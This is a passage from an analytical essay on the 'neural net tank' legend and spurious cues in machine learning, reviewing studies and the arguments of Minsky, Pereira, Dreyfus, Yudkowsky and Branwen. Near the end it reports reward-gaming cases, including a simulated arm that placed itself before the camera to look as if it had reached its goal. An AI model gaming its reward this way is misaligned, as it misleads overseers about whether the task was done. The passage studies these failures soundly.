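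To test whether image size affects how a network assigns images to collections, researchers made textures with no recognisable content and gave them to a network trained on the real collections. The network assigned 808 of 1,000 textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels to DataComp, where that size is common. It assigned 510 of 1,000 textures measuring 640 by 640 to CC, where that larger size is common. These results show that size can affect the network's answer when there are no other cues, but not that it determines the answer for an ordinary photograph.

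Saleknia and Sabokrou also edited the cue in real pictures, by shrinking each one to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarging it again. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 70.9% for this network, and by similar amounts for two other networks. This is better evidence that the traces contribute, though shrinking a picture also destroys some of its content. Liu and He had reduced images to 64 by 64 pixels and still got 78.4% accuracy, after training on a hundred times as many images.

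Saleknia and Sabokrou's most striking result is less convincing. They shrank a copy of each picture, enlarged it again, and trained a network on the difference between the copy and the original. The network reached 88.5%, more than with the full pictures. They take this to mean that resizing traces alone are enough. But resizing softens the copy, so the difference still contains the picture's sharp edges, including the outlines of objects. Zeng and colleagues had got 71.0% from a simple drawing of the edges.

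Finally, they had a program sort the pictures into three groups by content, without telling it which collection each came from. The groups matched the collections only 47.0% of the time. This is good evidence that the collections are not three separate kinds of picture, but weaker evidence about how much their content differs. If 60% of one collection and 40% of another were outdoor scenes, grouping pictures into indoor and outdoor would match the collections poorly, but a classifier could still use the difference.

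The captions and the resizing experiment suggest that both content and processing help identify the collections. Neither study establishes how much each contributes to the 84.7%.

### Recognising a source and using it

Medical researchers have also tested whether a model can tell which dataset an image came from. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, ran this test on four public collections of chest X-rays and altered the images in simple ways to look for what made the collections distinguishable. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a neural network identified the source of images from the same four collections almost perfectly.

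A disease classifier trained on those collections does not necessarily use the source. Training a network to name the source rewards it for finding any difference between the collections, but a disease classifier benefits only if the source helps to predict the disease. If 10% of the patients at each of two hospitals have pneumonia, knowing the hospital does not help to predict who has it. When Zech and colleagues gave both hospitals the same rate, the inflated score disappeared.

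Even when the source predicts the label, a classifier might not use it. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, started with breast X-rays from a Canadian screening programme, in which 149 of 5,997 examinations had suspicious findings. To give their classifier more examples, they added only abnormal cases from two outside collections, so every outside image in the training data was abnormal. The classifier's AUC on the Canadian images fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644.

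A second classifier, built on the same neural network, identified the source with an AUC of 0.9998. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues infer that the added cases had pushed the first classifier towards detecting the source instead of the disease. They did not check this by editing the images, and one of their results fits it poorly. When they also added outside abnormal cases to the test set, a classifier that relied on the source should have identified those cases easily. If those cases made up half of the abnormal images and the classifier ranked them all above the normal ones, the AUC would have been at least 0.8, but it was about 0.65. The outside collections consisted largely of obvious abnormalities, so the classifier may have learned to detect those and missed the subtler ones that screening has to find.

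Ramos and colleagues tested the recognition of cues separately from their use. They studied 47 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Given only these numbers, a simple classifier could often identify which of six compression levels a picture had, and for some encoders it was right more than 80% of the time. It could also identify the camera's manufacturer more often than chance, even when the researchers covered 95% of the picture to hide its content.

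To see whether these traces affected object recognition, the researchers classified each test picture by finding the training pictures whose numbers were most similar. In one version, only training pictures of the correct class had the same compression as the test picture. In the other, only pictures of the wrong classes did. The objects were the same in both versions, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the compression. For some encoders the effect was large, and it could raise or lower accuracy depending on the arrangement. But the researchers had tied compression perfectly to class, separately for each test picture, so the experiment measures how far a trace can mislead an encoder, not how often it does so in ordinary use.

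## What the stories were used to argue, and the replies

Minsky told the chorale and tank stories while leading up to a criticism of what his own field publishes. In the next part of the same recording, *Why we should publish failures in AI research* (Minsky, 2011), he says that researchers publish experiments in which a machine seems to learn, but hardly ever report that they tried to teach one to tell cats from dogs with 4,000 pictures and did little better than chance. He attributes this partly to money. A physicist can win a Nobel Prize by showing that an old theory isn't quite right, but an AI researcher who publishes a failure may lose the company that funds the work.

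### Unpublished failures

The two stories fit this complaint only loosely, because both machines got high scores. Still, publishing only successes would make spurious cues more common among published results than among all experiments. Suppose that in 100 experiments, ten machines learn the intended class, ten score well through a spurious cue, and 80 do little better than chance. If researchers publish only the high scores, half of the published results rest on spurious cues, although only a tenth of the experiments did. Publishing the other 80 would show how hard the task is, but it would not tell readers which ten of the 20 successes to distrust. Identifying those ten would require testing the machines again under other conditions.

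Researchers of the period did publish some failures, such as Murray's false alarms on the letter X and Bledsoe's high error rate on Highleyman's characters. The Philco group kept quiet about its tank detector because the Army had classified the reports, which is not the reason Minsky gives.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus made a narrower charge in 1992, in the article that contains the tank legend. They wrote that the few success stories about neural networks came from training many networks with different settings and publicising the one that did best on a set of additional test cases. If 20 networks are guessing and each classifies 100 pictures, the best will typically score about 59%. Selecting the best network can therefore make guessing look modestly successful, but it cannot produce the perfect score in the tank story.

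### Minsky's part in the perceptron dispute

Minsky had a stake in the dispute over perceptrons. Olazaran describes the history of neural networks as a controversy that was settled against them in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. Many people blamed Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* for their decline. Papert's essay *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert) tells this accusation as a fairy tale about two sister sciences. The sister who builds her models out of computer programs wants to keep the research money of "Lord DARPA", the US Defense Department's research agency, for herself, and Minsky and Papert play the huntsman sent to kill the other sister.

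Critics of the book objected to its scope rather than to the correctness of its theorems. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, quotes a passage to the effect that the work showed the limits of only the weakest kind of perceptron and did not address networks with several layers. Minsky never accepted this. In *The problem with perceptrons*, he says that a network without internal loops cannot learn to count the objects in a picture, and he calls it a "false rumor" that a new training method had removed the limitation. Taken literally, his claim is too strong, because Rosenblatt's machine with one unit for every possible image could reproduce any labelling of pictures of a fixed size, including one based on the number of objects. That machine would need an absurd number of units, so Minsky's point is about networks of a practical size.

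Minsky's theorems concern limits on what a machine can compute, however good its examples are. In the chorale and tank stories, the problem was that the examples did not show which of two features people meant, and even a machine without such limits could have learned the wrong one. The stories therefore do not support his side of the dispute, though an audience that heard them right after his remarks on perceptrons might easily have thought they did.

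His part in the quarrel is a reason to treat the tank story with some caution, since he did not witness it and it makes perceptrons look foolish. The quarrel matters less for the chorales, because he says he looked at the pages himself. It also matters little for his complaint about publication, which he directs at artificial intelligence in general.

According to Olazaran, experiments alone never close a scientific controversy, because either side can always challenge the details of the other's work. In his account, a dispute ends when one side gathers more allies and resources than the other can match. That may describe how funders and students abandoned neural networks. It is less convincing for a narrow question such as whether a classifier relies on the corner of a page, because most people would accept the result of covering the corner and running the classifier again.

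### Pereira's reply: any model fitted to data

Pereira repeated the tank story in 1994 in reply to a question about mortgages. In *RISKS Digest 16.40* (1994), Fred Baube had asked whether a bank could use a neural network to hide redlining, the practice of refusing loans to people in particular districts. The bank could train the network on past decisions that already contained redlining and then throw the training data away. If accused, it could say that it relied on an objective computer program.

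Pereira replied in RISKS Forum (1994) that this holds for any decision model trained from data, including decision trees and Bayesian models. He called it "GIGO" (garbage in, garbage out). He agreed that a network has so many adjustable numbers that it is hard to attribute a decision to any one of them, but he thought inspecting them was the wrong approach. He said developers should document how the model behaves on held-out data, hand over those data for checking, and take responsibility for any bias. Jan Vorbrüggen, a neural network researcher in Bochum, agreed that any other statistical technique would have the same problem.

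Later cases support Pereira, and the stories are a poor argument against neural networks in particular. The pneumonia project's rule learner and logistic regression both learned the asthma pattern, and the classifier that relied on the copyright tag was the older, simpler one, not the neural network.

The first qualification is that neural networks are exposed to more spurious cues because people give them rawer data. A model that receives 46 chosen variables can use only the information in them, but one that receives raw pixels can also use scratches, captions and the colour of the border. The second is that Pereira's remedy may not work with the original test data. He said that a model's biases should show in its performance on "its test data or new test sets", but in the story he told at the end of the same message, the original test data had the same fault as the training data, and only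 the new images from the client revealed it.

Redlining is also a different fault from the one in the tank story. If a network learns from loan officers who refused everyone in a district, the district does predict the label, and will keep predicting it as long as the officers stay the same. Pereira saw that the problem was the label, and distinguished data that record people's decisions from data that record outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid. Photographing more tanks in better weather could correct the tank data, but more decisions by the same officers would contain the same prejudice.

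### Dreyfus and Dreyfus: must a network be like us?

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus drew the largest conclusion from the tank story, but they had reached most of it before they told the story in print. In their 1988 essay, they begin by saying that an intelligent network must generalise, which means responding to new inputs as it did to earlier inputs of the same type. They then ask what counts as the same type. An intelligence test that asks for the next number in a sequence has many possible answers, and people agree on one only because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. When a network gives an unexpected answer, one could say that it had been using a different definition of the type.

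The Dreyfus brothers considered an obvious solution, in which the designer builds the network so that it can learn only certain kinds of rule, and enough examples then leave only one of those rules that fits. They objected that the good sense would then come from the designer, not the network, which would do well in the situation the designer had in mind but could not adapt to another. They concluded that "perhaps" a network must share the size, architecture and initial connections of the human brain to generalise as people do. They added that, to learn from its own experience, it would also require human needs and emotions and a humanlike body.

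By 1992 Dreyfus and Dreyfus had dropped the "perhaps". They tell the tank story and say it illustrates the general point that a network must share the brain's size, architecture, initial connections and configuration, as well as human socialisation. The only new support for this more confident claim was the anecdote, which they themselves called a legend.

Even if every detail were true, the story would not show that every network unlike a human brain will generalise differently from people, because it describes only one network that did so on one occasion. The brothers would also need to rule out simpler remedies, such as more varied photographs. If the Army had photographed tanks and empty woods in both kinds of weather, shadows would not have predicted the label, and the same network might have learned something about tanks without having a body or an upbringing.

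It is also unclear whether a person would have done better with the same information. If people were shown two unnamed piles of photographs, one sunny and one cloudy, and asked to sort new photographs into them, many would sort by the weather, and they would be right to. The network was in the same position, since nothing in its training indicated that the piles were about tanks.

The brothers reply that a person who saw soldiers taking the photographs would guess, from having lived among people, that the soldiers cared about tanks and not the weather. This is a serious point about how people resolve ambiguous examples, and it holds even without the tank story. But it supports the claim that a learner needs some knowledge of what people care about, not that it needs a brain of the same size with the same initial connections. Human brains differ in their wiring and experience, and the brothers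 themselves stress that experts who have seen different cases in a different order still tend to agree.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus's own proposal is milder than their conclusion. In the published abstract of their 1992 article, they say that their theory of skill suggests how to avoid the problem of getting networks to generalise like people. They propose training a network the way a person learns, starting with rules and facts and moving on to responses to whole situations. Such training would be pointless if only a copy of a human being could succeed.

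They also argued that two networks that agree on all the training cases may differ completely on new ones, so there is little reason to trust either. This is possible in principle, but *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* cites several studies in which image classifiers lost only a little accuracy on newly collected pictures, and those that did better on the old pictures usually did better on the new ones. If networks generalised in completely different ways, their ranking on the old pictures would be a poor guide to their ranking on the new ones.

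### Yudkowsky: examples do not fix the concept

Yudkowsky used the tank story against Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal for making advanced AI safe. Hibbard suggested that machines should first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what had been learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that those machines would want people to be happy. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do, and that a smiley face would not fool it.

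In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replies that this argument confuses telling two things apart with deciding whether they belong in the same category. Any machine can distinguish a smiley face from a human face, just as it can distinguish two photographs of a wood that are not identical. That does not determine whether it will classify the smiley face as a smile. The training examples might include smiles, frowns, cats and boats, but no molecular smiley face, so a rule that accepts the smiley face fits them as well as one that rejects it.

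He supports this by counting. A picture with n black or white pixels can take 2ⁿ forms, and a concept is any way of dividing those forms into members and non-members. After a machine has seen labels for m different pictures, the number of concepts that still fit is

2^(2ⁿ − m)

A grid of four pixels allows 16 possible pictures and 65,536 concepts. Labelling ten of the pictures leaves 64 concepts, which agree on those ten and disagree about the other six. Each further label halves the number of concepts left. For pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, the kind Yudkowsky considers, no achievable number of labels would make a noticeable difference.

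The mathematics is right, but it applies to every learner, including a child who learns what a smile is from a few dozen examples. Learning works only because learners prefer some of the fitting concepts to others, a preference that Yudkowsky, like most researchers, calls inductive bias. So the count proves that labels alone are not enough, but only experiments can settle whether some machine's preferences are close enough to ours. When Torralba and Efros tested their car classifiers on other collections, the classifiers did much worse but still usually beat chance, which they would not have done if they had picked a fitting concept at random.

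Hibbard could also add molecular smiley faces to the training data, labelled as not smiling. Yudkowsky replies that people cannot list the borderline cases in advance, because some will depend on inventions and moral questions that nobody has faced yet. He points out that photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not teach a machine what to do about a patient on life support.

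Hibbard's example also differs from the tank story in a way that makes it harder to dismiss. People choose the photographs that the network in the story receives, whereas Hibbard's machine would act on the world to bring about whatever it counted as smiling. Suppose a smile detector wrongly accepts one in a million possible scenes. Testing it on 1,000 random scenes gives about a 0.1% chance of finding a mistake. A machine that searches ten million scenes for the highest score will come across about ten mistakes, and one of them may well score higher than any real smile. An error rate that is harmless in a classifier could therefore be dangerous when the classifier defines a machine's goal.

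His argument does not depend on whether the tank failure happened, because he uses the story only to illustrate an abstract point.

### Branwen: real, but exaggerated

Branwen accepts that dataset artefacts can ruin a classifier, but thinks the tank story makes the problem look worse than it is. He argues in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that if such failures were common and serious, people could cite plenty of deployed systems that turned out to be worthless, and would not need to repeat a fiction from 50 years ago. He sees Torralba and Efros's results as fairly encouraging, since performance never fell to nearly zero.

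That is a lenient standard. A classifier that ranks pictures at random also scores above zero on their measure, and a detector can do better than guessing and still be useless to an army or a hospital. The shortage of examples is also weaker evidence if Minsky was right that people seldom publish failures, and firms have even less reason than researchers to describe a product that did not work.

Branwen does list real or possible cases. In one, the Soviet Union trained dogs during the Second World War to attack tanks, using its own tanks for practice. In the field the dogs sought out Soviet tanks instead of German ones, apparently because they recognised the smell of the fuel. This was one of several reasons the programme failed. In another, from 2016, Wu and Zhang claimed to recognise criminals from ID photographs. They later admitted that the criminals' photographs were all government-issued,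 while most of the others came from the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents. A classifier could therefore have scored well by telling official portraits from business ones, though nobody is known to have repeated the study with matched photographs.

His most specific claim, made about the image classifiers of 2017, is that a modern network would be very unlikely to fail by measuring brightness. He gives several reasons. The table pairs each reason with a known case or kind of cue that the safeguard it describes would not stop.

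| Safeguard | Effect on a brightness cue | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting all pictures to a standard brightness | Removes it | The copyright tag on the horses |
| Randomly brightening, recolouring and shifting the training pictures | Makes it unreliable | The deck of a particular fishing boat |
| A built-in preference for edges and shapes | Favours other features | Tags, rulers and metal tokens, which all have sharp edges |
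| Starting from a network trained on a large, varied collection | Gives it better features to begin with | The boats again; contestants had started from such networks |
| Looking at maps of what influenced the answer | Shows that the tank did not matter | Blue padding around aeroplanes, which researchers overlooked |
| Asking the network where the tank is | Brightness gives no answer | A cue next to the object, such as a ship's wake |

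He is probably right about brightness itself. Suppose the pictures of tanks are 20 grey levels darker than the others, and the pictures within each class are equally bright. A brightness threshold would then separate the classes without mistakes. If the researchers randomly brighten or darken every training picture, with a standard deviation of 40 levels, the best threshold will be wrong about 40% of the time during training.

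But the right-hand column contains most of the faults that researchers have confirmed in photographs. The third safeguard may even make some of them more likely, because a preference for sharp edges is as useful for finding a caption as for finding a tank. Branwen's argument therefore shows that modern methods protect against the cue in the legend, but it gives little evidence of how often they rely on other cues.

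### Evidence from newer networks

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Robert Geirhos and colleagues grouped many such failures together as "shortcut learning". They defined a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They treated shortcut learning as a common weakness of networks, which were by then far larger than anything in the tank story, and most researchers now use their term.

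Branwen had argued that training on many classes gradually eliminates such shortcuts, because a shortcut would have to work for hundreds of categories at once. The compression experiment that Stojnić and colleagues published in 2026 counts against this. Their network learned to use the compression setting even though knowing it would have raised the success rate of guessing only from 0.1% to about 2%, which shows that a network can learn a cue that solves only part of the task.

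The same experiment supports him in two other ways, since weak links did little harm and random changes to the training pictures made the network much less sensitive to the cue. Stojnić and colleagues also planted the cue themselves, as Ramos and colleagues did in their 2025 tests of image encoders, so neither study shows how often such cues occur in real data.

### Should people keep telling the story?

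Fraser wrote that it did not really matter whether the tank story was true, because it illustrated the problem so well. Branwen disagrees. He argues that people cannot learn from a myth how common the fault is, and that a myth is no use to people building tools to find such faults, who need real examples to test them on. He also thinks the story makes people complacent, because it suggests that neural networks are toys whose failures somebody can spot by comparing the photographs.

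One piece of evidence supports his view. Dietterich knew the tank story and still made the same mistake with his insects. The story may have helped him understand the bubbles once he saw them on the map, but he does not say so. Retellings have also changed the status of some stories, by dropping the Dreyfus brothers' word "legend" and by presenting the wolf and husky classifier as an accident.

These objections apply to telling an invented story as fact. An example that a teacher openly makes up does no such harm and lets the teacher choose the numbers. The horse tag and the hospital tokens are better still for most purposes, since they are just as easy to explain and people can look up what happened.

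### Wrong data and wrong goals

Branwen's last argument is that people who worry about AI should worry more about goals than about data. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* he collects cases in which a machine did what its designers rewarded rather than what they wanted. A program rewarded for hitting targets in a boat race circled to keep hitting them and never finished. A robot arm meant to stack one block on another was rewarded for raising the underside of the top block, so it knocked the block over, which raised the underside for a moment.

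Better data would not have helped in either case, and a more capable program would have exploited the reward more thoroughly. Branwen contrasts this with spurious cues, which he thinks tend to be self-limiting. When a system keeps learning while in use, each mistake it makes becomes a new training example that contradicts the cue.

This works only if somebody finds out about the mistake. In Baube's example nobody would, because a bank that refuses every applicant from a district never learns which of them would have repaid. In the pneumonia case, the hospital would find out, but from the deaths of patients with asthma whom it had sent home.

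The two kinds of failure are also harder to separate than Branwen suggests, and several items on his own list involve both. In one experiment, a second network learned from people's judgements to reward a simulated robot arm for reaching its goal. The arm learned to stop between the goal and the camera, where it only looked as if it had arrived. Its training objective was wrong because the second network had learned it from views in which the arm looked as if it had reached the goal only when it had. Hibbard's smile detector would have had the same weakness.

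Another item is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a chip in 1996 to tell two tones apart. It worked perfectly only within the ten-degree range of room temperatures it had been exposed to over two weeks, and it got worse when he moved it to another part of the chip. The goal of separating the tones was sound, but the circuit had come to depend on the conditions in one laboratory, as the network in the tank story is supposed to have depended on the weather.
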